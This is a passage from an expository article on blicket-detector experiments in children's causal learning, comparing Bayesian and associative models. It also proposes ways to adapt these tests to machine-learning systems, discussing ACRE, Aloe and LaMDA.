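| Only A is | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Only B is | 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Both are | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Probability that B is a blicket | 6/36 = 0.17 | 6/11 = 0.55 | 1/6 = 0.17 | 5/5 = 1 |
| The same, if 10 of 12 blocks are blickets | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.83 | 1 |

If ρ is the base rate (the share of blocks that are blickets), the probability that B is a blicket rises from ρ to 1/(2 − ρ) after AB+. It falls back to ρ if A then works alone, and rises to 1 if A fails. A second AB+ trial changes nothing, because it rules out no further pairs. Once A has worked alone, it is enough to explain the joint trials, so they no longer provide evidence about B.

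The base rate also determines how informative the comparison is. A Bayesian learner's belief in B differs between the two conditions by 1 − ρ, which is 0.83 when blickets are rare but only 0.17 when they are common. A tester who makes blickets common will have trouble telling even a perfect Bayesian learner from an associative one.

The account fits the 2004 results only roughly. About half the blocks in the pretest were blickets, so after A worked, a Bayesian learner should have been evenly divided about whether B was a blicket. The youngest children matched this prediction at 50%, but the overall figure was 31%, so older children doubted B more than the model predicts. Tenenbaum and Griffiths make the model fit by assuming children thought blickets were somewhat rare.

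The strict activation law also cannot describe the two-cause task of 2001, in which B failed once and then worked twice. A deterministic blicket would have worked every time, so a learner who called B a blicket must have allowed for some unreliability.

### Changing how common blickets are

If children reason this way, changing the base rate should change what they say about B, even when the trials with A and B are the same. Sobel, Tenenbaum and Gopnik tested this in another 2004 experiment. Children watched 12 identical blocks being tested, of which either 2 or 10 set off the machine, and sorted them into blickets and non-blickets. They also saw that a blicket set off the machine even with a non-blicket beside it. The experimenter then took two new blocks from the same box and showed AB+ followed by A+.

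*Domain-Specific Causal Knowledge and Children's Reasoning about Possibility* (Sobel, 2011) reports that four-year-olds called B a blicket about 20% of the time when blickets were rare and about 80% when they were common. The model gives 17% and 83%. Comparing these figures assumes that the share of children saying yes reflects how likely each child thought it was that B was a blicket, but a child who put the chance at 17% and wanted to be right would always say no. The experimenter also told children in the rare condition that most of the blocks were not blickets, so they didn't have to work out the base rate from what they saw.

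An associative learner might also show some effect of the base rate. Because the blocks looked the same, it could transfer associative strength from the 12 training blocks to B. But the same transfer would tend to raise B's strength after A+ and lower it after A−, and children's judgments of B in the earlier experiment moved in the opposite direction. A tester should therefore vary A's last trial as well as the base rate.

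Three-year-olds called B a blicket about 80% of the time at either base rate. Sobel's explanation is that they don't yet assume a stable mechanism linking blickets to the machine. If a blicket can fail, A might have failed during the joint trials and B might have set off the machine, so B is more likely to be a blicket than the base rate implies. This effect alone is too small to explain the 80%. If 2 in 12 blocks are blickets, a blicket fails half the time, and nothing else ever sets off the machine, B's chance of being a blicket after two AB+ trials and then A+ is only 0.31. Sobel adds that children who lack the assumption will tend to go by association, which fits the 80% better.

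Sobel and Munro (2006), in *When Mr. Blicket Wants It, Children Are Bayesian*, tested this explanation by giving the box a cardboard face. "Mr. Blicket" answered the experimenter by lighting up, and the experimenter told the child that Mr. Blicket would show which objects he liked. Three-year-olds have some understanding of desire, so they might expect a stable reason behind his likes. Mr. Blicket liked 2 of the first 12 blocks, then A and B together, then A alone. Of 25 three-year-olds, 11 (44%) said that he liked B. In the 2004 experiment with the ordinary machine, 13 of 16 had called B a blicket.

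The face alone doesn't explain the lower figure of 44%. In later control experiments that Sobel describes, the face made no difference when the light meant that Mr. Blicket was "thinking about" an object (72% chose B) or that he knew it was a blicket (80%). With an ordinary machine that sometimes lit up by itself, 72% also chose B. Although 44% is still well above the base rate, the result shows that a learner that can use indirect evidence can still fail on B because it has the wrong idea of the machine.

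### Where the Bayesian model fits only in part

A simpler strategy would also explain what the four-year-olds did. After A works alone, a child could deduce that A is a blicket, recognize that B is still uncertain, and use the base rate to judge B. She would give the same answer as a Bayesian learner without weighing any probabilities. Griffiths, Sobel and colleagues set out to distinguish these strategies in *Bayes and blickets*.

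Griffiths and colleagues began with 60 students, who tested "super pencils" on a disguised coffee maker. Five groups saw different base rates of super pencils, from 2 in 12 to 10 in 12. They rated how likely A and B were to be super pencils before the trials, after AB+ and after A+. The correlation between the model's predictions and the average ratings was 0.97. The exception was the group that saw 6 super pencils in 12, whose final rating of B was lower than their first. Older children had also doubted B too strongly. The researchers suggest that these students may have reasoned that if one of the two was a super pencil, the other was not.

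The next design has three objects and never shows any of them alone. After AB+ and then AC+, we can't deduce whether A is a blicket, since B and C might both be blickets. But if blickets are rare, A is the more likely explanation. Twenty students who had seen a base rate of 2 in 12 rated A at 6.7 out of 10, and B and C at 3.4. They ranked the objects in the same order as the model, but their ratings were less extreme than its 0.88 and 0.27.

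Griffiths and colleagues then gave the task to sixteen four-year-olds, again with 2 blickets in 12. For comparison, the children also saw two new blocks, X and Y, light up the machine together once. The Rescorla–Wagner strengths in the table below start at zero, with a learning rate of 0.25.

| Block | Trials | Bayesian belief | Rescorla–Wagner strength | Children who called it a blicket |
|---|---|---|---|---|
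| A | AB+, AC+ | 0.88 | 0.44 | 87% |
| B | AB+ | 0.27 | 0.25 | 63% |
| C | AC+ | 0.27 | 0.19 | 50% |
| X and Y | XY+ | 0.55 | 0.25 | 87% each |

The model correctly predicts the direction of the significant differences: children chose A more often than B and C taken together, and X and Y more often than B and C. Griffiths and colleagues say that it correctly predicts all the effects they observed, but it is wrong about how often children chose most of the objects. Children called B and C blickets about twice as often as predicted, and chose X and Y as readily as A.

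The task is also a weaker test of associative learning than it appears. The Rescorla–Wagner rule predicts C's deficit, because A already has some strength when C is added. The useful comparison is between B and the new pair, X and Y, because the rule gives all three the same strength. Children chose B less often than X or Y, but with only sixteen children the difference was not significant.

Another experiment changed children's beliefs about the machine's reliability. Twenty-four four-year-olds first saw six objects tested three times each. For half the children, each object always worked or never did. For the others, most of the blickets worked only some of the time. All the children then saw the one-cause sequence from 2001 (A+, B−, AB+, AB+). Those who had seen a reliable machine called B a blicket 8% of the time, compared with 79% for those who had seen an unreliable one. As with Mr.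 Blicket, children's beliefs about the machine changed what they concluded from the same evidence.

The model predicts the direction of this effect but not its size. In another task, B failed once alone and never appeared with A, and the children with the unreliable machine called it a blicket only 21% of the time. With the settings that Griffiths and colleagues used for adults, the model gives B about a 0.40 probability of being a blicket in the one-cause task and 0.36 in this one. The joint trials barely raise this probability because A explains them. The children evidently gave B a good deal of credit for those trials, just as they had with X and Y. Unlike adults, they also didn't treat three failures as stronger evidence against B than one. Four-year-olds can use evidence about one block to revise their view of another, but they don't weigh it as the model does.

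### A template for testing a model

To adapt these designs, a tester needs a counterpart for each part of the child's task. Suppose a model learns to sort code into "accept" and "reject". Correctness stands for object A, comments stand for object B, and the label "accept" stands for the machine lighting up. Code with neither feature always gets "reject". The tester wants to know how the model labels a new snippet that has comments and an obvious bug, which is B without A.

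| Design | Evidence | Deciding trial | Control | Answer expected from a causal learner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screening-off | Correct with comments: accept, twice. Correct without comments: accept, once | Buggy with comments: reject | Each feature appears alone with the same success rates (3 of 3 and 2 of 3) | Reject; in the control, usually accept |
| Indirect screening-off | Correct with comments: accept, twice | Correct without comments: reject | Backwards blocking | Accept |
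| Backwards blocking | Correct with comments: accept, twice | Correct without comments: accept | Indirect screening-off | Reject, if few features matter |

The labels in the indirect screening-off row are deliberately perverse, because acceptance there depends on the comments rather than on whether the code has bugs. Without that condition, a model that rejects buggy code might only be applying its existing beliefs about bugs. Such beliefs are likely to be strong in a language model, so the tester should also run the designs with the two features swapped, or with made-up features the model has not seen before.

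She should tell the model that either feature alone is enough for acceptance and that the labels contain no errors, and check that it has understood. Otherwise it may fail for the same reason as the three-year-olds, who lacked the right assumption about the machine. She also needs to make causes rare, for instance by first showing the model twelve features of which only two earn acceptance. She can run a third group of trials that stops after the joint evidence, like the one with X and Y, to see how the model treats B before the deciding trial. If it already rejects commented code with bugs at that point, a rejection after the deciding trial is not evidence of backwards blocking.

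The counterpart of "make it go" is to give the model a rejected snippet that has a bug and no comments, and ask for one change that would get it accepted. After indirect screening-off, the model should add comments without fixing the bug.

All of this evidence can go into a prompt, with the deciding trial shown once, at the end. To test what a model learns through training, the tester has to train it in stages, with the joint examples first and the deciding examples afterwards. If she shuffles them together, even the Rescorla–Wagner rule will eventually give the right answer.

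## Add controls that an associative learner would fail

An associative learner can pass some of the children's tests even without shuffled training. Ten years before Sobel, Tenenbaum and Gopnik published their experiments, psychologists had revised the Rescorla–Wagner rule in a way that lets it do so. A tester who copies the designs therefore needs to know which learners they exclude.

### Letting an absent cue lose strength

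Van Hamme and Wasserman (1994), in *Cue Competition in Causality Judgments*, asked students which foods were giving an imaginary patient an allergic reaction. The patient ate food X with either A or B, and the students rated all three foods after each of 16 days. Their ratings of a food changed even on days when the patient had not eaten it. Van Hamme and Wasserman therefore modified the Rescorla–Wagner rule so that the strength of absent cues also changes. In the usual form of the modified rule, a relevant but absent cue has a negative learning rate, so it loses strength when the outcome occurs unexpectedly and gains strength when an expected outcome does not occur.

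In the earlier example, both blocks have a strength of 0.375 after two AB+ trials. Assume a learning rate of −0.1 for absent cues. If A is then tested alone and works, the error is 1 − 0.375 = 0.625, and B falls to 0.31. If A fails, the error is −0.375, and B rises to 0.41. Both changes match the direction of the children's answers.

According to Benton, Kamper and colleagues (2024), in *Don’t throw the associative baby out with the Bayesian bathwater*, the modified rule still doesn't predict that children's answers about B will depend on how common blickets are. But other associative learners can produce that effect. Musca and Vallabha (2005), in *A non-Bayesian Account of the “Causal Reasoning” in Sobel, Tenenbaum & Gopnik*, used two networks. One learns new events while the other supplies approximate copies of old ones. The learner therefore keeps training on AB+ while it learns about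 A alone, which corrects B's strength.

To explain the base-rate effect, Musca and Vallabha describe a simpler network with one extra input that is always on. If most blocks have set off the machine, this input acquires a large positive weight, and the network tends to output yes for any new block. They matched most of the results for both age groups by changing only the amount of practice on old events, but did not match the three-year-olds' readiness to call B a blicket even when blickets were rare.

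### A network that passes

McClelland and Thompson (2007), in *Using domain-general principles to explain children's causal reasoning abilities*, went further with a network that predicts whether the detector will light up with one or two objects on it. Each object is a pattern over nine input units, which stand for its features. These feed two intermediate units, which represent the object, and the intermediate units feed a single output unit. Each of two positions on the detector has its own set of input and intermediate units. The two sets share connection weights, so what the network learns about an object in one position also applies in the other.

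To stand in for what a child already knows, McClelland and Thompson first trained the network on three objects that always produced the effect, three that never did, and all nine pairs of one effective and one ineffective object, which also always produced it. From these the network learned an approximation of the OR rule. They then froze the weights, so that during the experiment the network could change only its representations of the new blocks. It went through all the events in rotation, adjusting the representations slightly each time, until they stopped changing.

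After AB+ and A−, the network's output was 0.99 for B and 0.01 for A. In the one-cause task, its output for B was 0.01. After backwards blocking, its output for B was 0.22 when blickets were rare and 0.84 when they were common. McClelland and Thompson give the four-year-olds' figures as 25% and 81%. The network also reproduced a result from another study, in which children did not expect that speaking to a machine could make it work but came to accept it.

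Much of this success depends on the replay. When the network learned the events one at a time in their original order, B did not change after A's solo trial, for the same reason as under the Rescorla–Wagner rule. McClelland and Thompson doubt that a child would rehearse the events so many times, but they found that a single recollection is nearly enough. The learner must postpone judgment on AB+, learn about A, then recall AB+ and update both blocks. With this procedure, B ended at 0.93 if A failed and 0.35 if it worked. The network also began with the OR rule from its earlier experience, so the simulation doesn't show that association alone is enough for a learner without that experience.

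Defenders of Bayesian models can reply that the network is compatible with their approach. Griffiths (2010) describes that approach as starting from the ideal solution to a problem, then treating mental processes as ways of approximating it and the brain as the machinery that carries them out. On this view, McClelland and Thompson have proposed a mechanism by which a child might approximate the Bayesian answer. They would accept part of this, since they use Bayesian inference as a standard too. They object mainly to the claim that children have a separate mental module for causes.

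The reply is reasonable, but accepting it means accepting that these tasks can't reveal the mechanism. It is more useful for a tester to treat "associative learner" as the name of a specific rule that makes specific predictions. Trials can show whether a neural network's answers match those of a given rule, but not whether the network is associative in some general sense.

### The unrelated block

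The original design compares children's answers about B after A works with their answers after A fails. A difference could mean that seeing A work makes children doubt B, that seeing A fail makes them credit B, or both. McCormack and colleagues, in *Cue Competition Effects and Young Children’s Causal and Counterfactual Inferences* (2009), separated these possibilities with a control in which A and B activate the machine together and an unrelated block, C, then activates it alone. C's success is not evidence about B, so if children call B a blicket less often after seeing A work alone than after seeing C work alone, they must be using what they saw A do.

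McCormack and colleagues first repeated the original comparison without the control. Four-year-olds called B a blicket 58% of the time when A had worked and 100% when it had failed, close to the original results. They then tested new groups of children with the control trials included. The table below gives the new groups' answers about B, followed by what several learners would conclude. The Rescorla–Wagner learners start from zero with a learning rate of 0.25, and the rate for absent cues is again −0.1.

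| | AB+, then A works | AB+, then C works | AB+, then A fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-year-olds | 92% | 95% | 97% |
| Five- and six-year-olds | 50% | 76% | 100% |
| Rescorla–Wagner, events in order | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| Modified rule, all absent cues change | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.41 |
| Modified rule, only absent partners change | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.41 |
| Rescorla–Wagner, events replayed until stable | 0 | 0.50 | 1 |
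| Bayesian, half of all blocks are blickets | 0.50 | 0.67 | 1 |

The older children doubted that B was a cause when A had worked on its own, and thought it was one when A had failed. Their answers are close to the Bayesian figures, though with 23 children in the group the match could be partly luck. Seeing A alone before or after the joint trials also made no difference, whereas the original Rescorla–Wagner rule predicts blocking only if A comes first.

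The control excludes some associative learners but not others. A learner that applies the Rescorla–Wagner rule to the events in order gives B the same strength in every column. If the modified rule changes the strength of every absent cue, it lowers B more after C works than after A works, because C's success is more surprising. But the modified rule passes if it changes only absent cues that have appeared with the block now on the machine. The original rule with replay also passes. The replay learner matters most for machine learning because it is the closest of these learners to a network in ordinary training.

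Of the 38 four-year-olds (19 of whom saw A or C alone first), 30 answered as if every block were a blicket unless they had seen it fail. McCormack and colleagues suspect that children in the original design treated the two questions as a choice between A and B, so that saying yes to A meant saying no to B. The control trials may have discouraged this reading. If their suspicion is correct, the earlier experiments are not good evidence that four-year-olds do backwards blocking.

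Four-year-olds may still be able to doubt B, but perhaps only after learning that blickets are rare. First, a Bayesian learner's belief in B differs between the control and backwards blocking by 1/(2 − ρ) − ρ, where ρ is the base rate. That is 0.17 if half the blocks are blickets, but only 0.01 if nine in ten are. Children who assume that nearly everything is a blicket would therefore show almost no difference even if they reasoned perfectly. Second, when Sobel, Tenenbaum and Gopnik made blickets rare, four-year-olds called B a blicket 25% of the time after A had worked, compared with 78% for blocks in a new pair that had only been on the machine together. Treating the questions as a choice can't explain why they said yes to B far more often when blickets were common.

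McCormack and colleagues also asked other children what would have happened if the experimenter had put only B on the machine. Among five- and six-year-olds, 48% of answers were that it would have gone off when A had worked, compared with 69% in the control. Four-year-olds again showed no reliable difference. The children had never seen B alone, so the older ones were applying their conclusion to an event they had not observed.

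### More blocks and more to remember

Benton and colleagues kept this control and made the task harder. They reasoned that an associative learner only has to track one associative strength per object, so its work grows in proportion to the number of objects. A Bayesian learner has to consider every combination of blickets and non-blickets: 4 possibilities for two objects, 8 for three and 16 for four. Children who can't keep track of that many might fall back on association.

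In the first experiment, 63 five- and six-year-olds watched coloured circles drop onto a detector on a screen. Three of them, A, B and C, activated it together. Half the children then saw A activate it alone, and the other half saw A fail. In the control trials, three other objects activated the detector together, and then a fourth, D, did alone what A had done. Children who had seen A work were less likely to call B and C blickets than to call the three control objects blickets, with odds about a fifth as high. When A had failed, children's answers about B and C did not differ reliably from their answers about the controls, though the result was borderline (p = 0.052).

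The second experiment, with 64 other children of the same ages, used two objects in the second step. After ABC+, children saw A and B together either activate the machine or fail to activate it. In the control, they saw two new objects, D and E, do one or the other instead. This time, children showed no reliable sign of revising their view of C in either condition.

Benton and colleagues attribute the change to the heavier load, but the second experiment also changed what the evidence implied. If half of all objects are blickets, a Bayesian learner gives C a 0.57 probability of being a blicket after ABC+. When A alone fails, that rises only to 0.67, so the weak result in the first experiment is not surprising. When A and B fail together, it rises to 1 because C is the only candidate left, but children did not use this evidence, even though it was the clearest in either experiment.

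Some children may have used it without their answers showing it, because they were already saying yes to most of the control objects. Others may have lost track of events. Benton and colleagues found no reliable differences between objects in the overall analysis of their second experiment. But children who had noticed A and B failing together should have rejected both, whether they reasoned in a Bayesian or an associative way. Forgetting therefore seems at least as likely an explanation as a switch from Bayesian to associative reasoning.

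They then fitted two models to the answers. One was Bayesian, with the share of blickets set at various values from 0.5 up. The other was a network with no intermediate units, trained by a rule equivalent to Rescorla–Wagner. The figures below are root mean square errors, which measure the typical gap between each model's predictions and the share of children who said yes, so lower is better.

| | Associative | Bayesian |
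|---|---|---|
| First experiment, all trials | 0.15 | 0.17 |
| Experimental trials only | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Control trials only | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Second experiment, all trials | 0.13 | 0.16 |
| Experimental trials only | 0.16 | 0.14 |
| Control trials only | 0.11 | 0.17 |

The associative model fits better overall in both experiments. Benton and colleagues conclude that children relied more on association, with some Bayesian inference alongside it. But the model's entire advantage comes from the control trials. In the first experiment's backwards-blocking controls, children called all four objects blickets about equally often. The associative model predicts this because each object had accompanied the light equally often. A Bayesian learner would be sure about D, which had worked alone, and less sure about the others. A habit of saying yes would also produce equal answers. On the experimental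 trials, where children had to revise their view of an absent object, the associative model fit as well as the Bayesian model once and worse once. It also can't produce the doubt about B and C that children showed in the first experiment.

Benton and colleagues list further limits. They didn't show children how common blickets were, and they compared the models with group averages of yes-or-no answers, which may hide subtler judgments. They also never ran the Bayesian model with the assumption that blickets were rare. The study is good evidence that five- and six-year-olds' use of indirect evidence is fragile, but weak evidence about how they reason when they don't use it.

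### Associations between things that never appeared together

A learner can sometimes handle a test case it has never seen by association alone, because associations can form chains. In *second-order correlation learning*, a learner who has seen A with B, and A with C, comes to connect B with C although the two never appeared together. Choi and Rakison (2025), in *First Contact*, studied this in 51 children aged roughly three to six. The children saw a red square with a purple diamond inside it and a green cylinder with a yellow circle inside it. They then saw a plain red square set off a machine and a plain green cylinder fail to do so. Finally, they chose between two blue triangles, one containing the diamond and the other the circle.

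The diamond had never been near the machine, but a child could connect the two through the red square. Children chose the expected triangle in 95 of 169 tests, or 56%, which is not reliably better than guessing. Choi and Rakison then asked each child which shapes had gone together, and counted a choice as correct if it followed from what the child remembered. That raised the score to 120 of 169, or 71%. The rescoring makes sense in principle, since a child who remembers the wrong pairing may still reason from it. But the memory questions came after the choice, so some children may have adjusted their memories to match it.

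In half the tests, the moving object stopped short of the one it seemed to affect. A learner that recorded only which events went together would do equally well with or without contact. Contact made no overall difference, but younger children did better with the gap and older children did better with contact. Choi and Rakison suggest that children's attention gradually shifts towards cues such as contact as they gain experience of physical causes. This is plausible, but the interaction with age only just reached significance (p = 0.049).

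Chains of association give a tester more correlates to check. Suppose a certain style of variable name appears with comments in a code model's early training data, and later training rewards comments in code without that style. The model may come to favour the style, although no rewarded snippet contained it. A tester who searched only the rewarded snippets for correlates would miss it.

### Teaching the learner that effects add up

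Another way to expose an associative learner is to change what the same evidence implies. With an ordinary blicket detector, seeing A activate the machine alone doesn't show whether B is also a blicket, because the machine can't light up any more than it already does. But if two blickets together produce a bigger effect than one, and A alone produces as much as A and B did together, then B contributes nothing. The simple Rescorla–Wagner rule gives the same result for both machines as long as the trials with A and B are the same.

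Beckers, De Houwer and colleagues (2005), in *Outcome Additivity and Outcome Maximality Influence Cue Competition in Human Causal Learning*, found that teaching adults whether effects add up changed how far they discounted B. Simms, McCormack and Beckers (2012), in *Additivity Pretraining and Cue Competition Effects*, tried this with children, using a toy robot whose tummy lit up when it "ate" certain foods. Some children first saw two effective foods light up more of the tummy than one, while others saw one or two foods light up the same amount. The training affected backwards blocking in six- and seven-year-olds but not in four- and five-year-olds. As expected, it didn't affect the children's conclusions when A failed, because B must then be the cause whether or not effects add up. In a second experiment, children who were better at answering questions about adding effects also showed more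 blocking.

Beaton and Benton (2024), in *Dancing on the ceiling*, got a different result with a blicket detector that had a meter beside it. Four-year-olds discounted B only after learning that effects add up, while five-year-olds did so whatever their training. The comparison included the unrelated-block control, but it had only 26 four-year-olds across three groups, so the estimate of the effect is very imprecise. Beaton and Benton also note that some associative theories might explain the training's effect. The training is still a useful manipulation, because it should not affect a learner that records only how often each block went with the light.

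### Putting the controls into a test

None of these controls excludes every associative learner. The tester should therefore write down at least two associative rules, including one that processes events in order and one that replays them. She should run each rule on exactly the trials that the system will see, then compare the rules' predictions with the system's answers on the diagnostic trials, because a model can have the better overall score and still miss the effect she is testing for.

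Suppose again that a model learns which code earns "accept", with correctness as feature A and comments as feature B. The unrelated-cue control needs a third feature, such as unit tests. Two fresh copies of the model see that correct code with comments earns "accept". The first copy then sees that correct code without comments also earns it. The second instead sees that buggy code with unit tests but no comments earns it. The tester then asks both about buggy code with comments. If the model is a causal learner, the first copy should be less inclined than the second to accept this code.

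She should run this comparison once with 2 of 12 features effective and once with 10 of 12. The table shows how strongly each kind of learner should expect "accept" for the commented, buggy code. The associative learner has an extra input that is always on, starts at the base rate, and replays only the joint and solo examples until its weights are stable.

| Learner | Effective features | After A works | After C works | Difference |
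|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian | 2 in 12 | 0.17 | 0.55 | 0.38 |
| Bayesian | 10 in 12 | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.02 |
| Associative with replay | 2 in 12 | 0.58 | 0.83 | 0.25 |
| Associative with replay | 10 in 12 | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.05 |

The Bayesian and associative learners both show a smaller difference when effective features are common, so that pattern can't show which one the model resembles. Their figures differ most for the commented code when effective features are rare and A has already worked, at 0.17 for the Bayesian learner and 0.58 for the associative one. A tester who can read the model's probability of "accept", not just its answer, can compare that probability with both figures.

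Adding features to increase the load on the model also changes the right answer. If *n* features appear together in accepted code, a Bayesian learner gives each a probability of ρ/(1 − (1 − ρ)ⁿ) of being effective. If 2 of 12 features are effective (ρ = 1/6), the expected difference between the control and backwards blocking falls from 0.38 for two features to 0.23 for three and 0.16 for four. So a weaker effect with more features doesn't by itself show that the model has started relying on association. To increase the load without changing the right answer, the tester can keep two features and put unrelated examples between the joint evidence and the deciding trial. She should also ask a separate copy of the model, given the same examples, which features earned "accept". If that copy can't name them, a failure on the main question may only mean that the model didn't remember the examples.

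## Give the watching tasks to machines

In the classic blicket studies, the child mostly watches. The experimenter picks the trials, and the child answers questions at the end. A few pictures or sentences can therefore hold all the evidence, which makes these tasks easy to give to a machine.

### Six pictures and four questions

*ACRE* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2021) turned the task into 30,000 problems for systems that interpret images. Each problem has ten computer-generated pictures. Six show objects on a machine that is either lit or dark. The other four each show one or more objects off the machine, and the system has to say whether they would light the machine, wouldn't light it, or whether the evidence isn't enough to tell. The blickets change from one problem to the next, so a system can't memorise them.

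The first three pictures do the job of the warm-up trials for children. One object lights the machine alone, another fails alone, and the two together light it. The other three pictures show combinations of new objects. Two of the four questions concern a single object, and two ask what would happen if someone added objects to a combination that had left the machine dark. The questions fall into four types:

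| Type | What the six pictures show | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | The object on the machine alone | On or off |
| Indirect | The object on a lit machine, with partners that failed without it | On |
| Screening-off | The object on a lit machine with others, but on a dark machine alone | Off |
| Backwards blocking | The object only on a lit machine, always with others that could explain the light | Undetermined |

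The problems come in three sets of 10,000, each with 6,000 for training. In the standard set, the test problems resemble the training problems. In the compositional set, the test objects have combinations of shape, material and colour that never occur in training. In the systematic set, the machine is lit in three of the six pictures during training and in four during testing.

### How the first systems scored

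The simplest system that Zhang and colleagues tried scores each object only by its co-occurrence with a lit machine. If a question shows several objects, the system uses the highest score among them. On the standard set, this rule got 99.29% of indirect questions right but only 1.66% of backwards-blocking questions, where every object has been on a lit machine but may still not be a blicket.

They also trained seven neural networks on the problems and built a neuro-symbolic system, NS-Opt, which combines a neural network with explicit causal reasoning. The network lists the objects in each picture and whether the machine is lit. A second program then fits equations that predict each item from the others, with no circular causes, and looks for the machine state that best fits them. The table gives the percentage of correct answers in the standard set for these systems and two of the seven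 networks.

| System | Direct | Indirect | Screening-off | Backwards blocking | Average of last three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Co-occurrence rule | 89 | 99 | 7 | 2 | 36 |
| MXGNet (network) | 28 | 30 | 15 | 59 | 35 |
| CNN-BERT (network) | 52 | 45 | 43 | 32 | 40 |
| NS-Opt | 92 | 69 | 85 | 12 | 56 |

The last column is a check on whether a system used the evidence at all. Each of the last three types has its own single correct answer, so a system that ignored the six pictures and gave "on", "off" and "undetermined" in any fixed proportions would average 33% across them. The seven networks averaged between 34% and 40%. MXGNet would get much the same scores, including its high score on backwards blocking, by answering "undetermined" to about six questions in ten, whatever the pictures showed.

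Zhang and colleagues conclude that the networks relied on co-occurrence. But the co-occurrence rule got 89% of direct questions right, while the networks got only between 28% and 56%. It seems more likely that the networks had learned very little, at least in the standard set.

NS-Opt did use the evidence and answered 66% of all questions correctly. It was weak on backwards blocking, probably because it settles on one set of equations, while the correct answer depends on accounting for the fact that several explanations fit the evidence.

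The problems are easier than these scores suggest. If any one blicket is enough to light the machine and blickets never fail, four steps answer every question:

1. Cross out every object that has been on a dark machine.
2. If the question contains only crossed-out objects, answer "off".
3. If some lit picture has all its remaining objects in the question, answer "on".
4. Otherwise, answer "undetermined".

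### A network that learned to answer

A neural network did much better soon afterwards. *Attention over learned object embeddings enables complex visual reasoning* (Ding, Hill and colleagues, 2020) describes a system called Aloe, and a later version of the paper includes results on ACRE. Aloe first uses a separate network to divide each picture into objects, and turns each object into a list of numbers. A transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, then compares all the objects in all the pictures at once. During training, it also has to fill in objects that the researchers have hidden. Nothing in the design is specific to blickets, and the researchers used the same settings as for an object-tracking task.

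| System and set | Direct | Indirect | Screening-off | Backwards blocking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NS-Opt, compositional | 93 | 76 | 88 | 13 |
| Aloe, compositional | 97 | 91 | 97 | 79 |
| NS-Opt, systematic | 95 | 88 | 83 | 16 |
| Aloe, systematic | 97 | 71 | 99 | 94 |

Aloe can't have got these scores by favouring one answer, since its average over the last three types is 88% or more in both sets. Ding and colleagues say the result dispels the notion that neural networks can only find correlations. The result does refute the claim that such networks can't learn to answer these questions. The blickets are new in every problem, so Aloe must have learned some way of using the six pictures.

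Aloe learned this from 6,000 problems with four questions each, or 24,000 questions with correct answers. A child in the backwards-blocking experiment of Sobel, Tenenbaum and Gopnik saw a few blocks tested and then three trials with A and B. The comparison is a little unfair to Aloe, because a four-year-old has spent years finding out what makes things happen. But Aloe practiced on the same type of question as the test, so it could learn from the answer key when to answer "undetermined". The child had to work out what the trials implied about B.

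Aloe's errors suggest it had not learned anything as general as the four steps. Those steps work as well with four lit pictures as with three, yet Aloe got only 71% of indirect questions right in the systematic set. The co-occurrence rule gets nearly all of those questions right. Aloe may have answered "undetermined" too often when more pictures were lit, which would also help explain its 94% on backwards blocking.

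A stricter test would change how the machine works. ACRE's compositional and systematic sets change the objects' appearance and the number of lit pictures, but a single blicket always activates the machine. When Griffiths and colleagues showed four-year-olds an unreliable machine, the children drew different conclusions from the same later trials. Learning only ACRE's answer pattern would not teach a system to make this adjustment.

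A low score on ACRE can also come from poor vision. Luo, Gong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards A Unified Neural Architecture for Visual Recognition and Reasoning*, trained a transformer on the compositional set after training it on various visual tasks. It answered 84% of questions correctly if it had first learned to locate objects in everyday photographs, but only 41% to 44% if it had first learned to count objects in artificial scenes, even though the causal problems were the same. The networks of 2021 may therefore have failed partly because they couldn't keep track of which object was which.

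### What changed in translation

ACRE differs from the children's experiments in what counts as a correct answer. After A and B have lit the machine together and A has lit it alone, the correct answer for B in ACRE is "undetermined". That is logically right, but children tend to say that B is not a blicket. Sobel, Tenenbaum and Gopnik asked for a yes or a no, and either answer would be wrong under ACRE's scoring.

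The "undetermined" label also covers two cases that the children's experiments separate. An object counts as backwards-blocked in ACRE if the system has never seen it alone and its partners could explain the light. This includes B after A has set off the machine alone, but also each block in a new pair that has only been on the machine together. Four-year-olds who had learned that blickets were rare called B a blicket far less often than they did the blocks in a new pair.

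A system that follows the four steps would therefore get a perfect score on ACRE's backwards-blocking questions without ever lowering its estimate of B. The steps are sound reasoning about causes, but they ignore how common blickets are and treat B the same way whether or not A has worked alone. Aloe's score of 94% therefore doesn't show whether Aloe does what the children did.

The associative baseline has a problem too. Zhang and colleagues call their co-occurrence rule the Rescorla–Wagner model, but it doesn't make objects that are on the machine together share the credit for the light, which is that model's defining feature. The difference matters for screening-off. In the first three pictures of every problem, A works alone, B fails alone and the two work together. With replay, the real Rescorla–Wagner rule settles at 1 for A and 0 for B, so it correctly predicts that B alone will leave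 the machine off. The co-occurrence rule got 7% of such questions right.

The real rule would also give each member of a new pair a strength of 0.5, which a tester could reasonably read as "undetermined". It would still make mistakes. If A and B leave the machine dark, and B and C then light it, the rule settles at 0.33 for B and 0.67 for C, although B can't be a blicket and C must be. But ACRE's baseline scores are evidence only against counting co-occurrences, and don't show how well an associative learner can do.

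### LaMDA and the Zerpda

Language models don't need vision for these tasks if the tester describes the trials in words. Kosoy, Reagan and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Machines and Children*, did this with LaMDA, an early Google language model with 137 billion parameters. They rewrote twelve developmental experiments as conversations and ran each ten times. They renamed the blicket a "Zerpda" because LaMDA had cited published blicket papers in response to pilot questions.

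Raters scored the responses from 0 to 5. A 5 meant a fully correct response, and a 1 meant a human-like response that was less than a quarter correct. LaMDA scored 0 if it failed a control question or gave a made-up or irrelevant answer. It averaged 4.33 on social and moral tasks but 1.34 on causal ones. Scores in the six blicket conditions ranged from 0.44 to 1.12 and averaged 0.88. One response identified the Zerpda, without hedging, as a bright blue wig.

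Kosoy and colleagues suggest that this kind of causal learning may require exploring the real world and can't come from language alone. The blicket scores only weakly support that. An average below 1 on this scale means that LaMDA often failed to give a relevant answer, so we can learn little from them about how it would have reasoned from the evidence.

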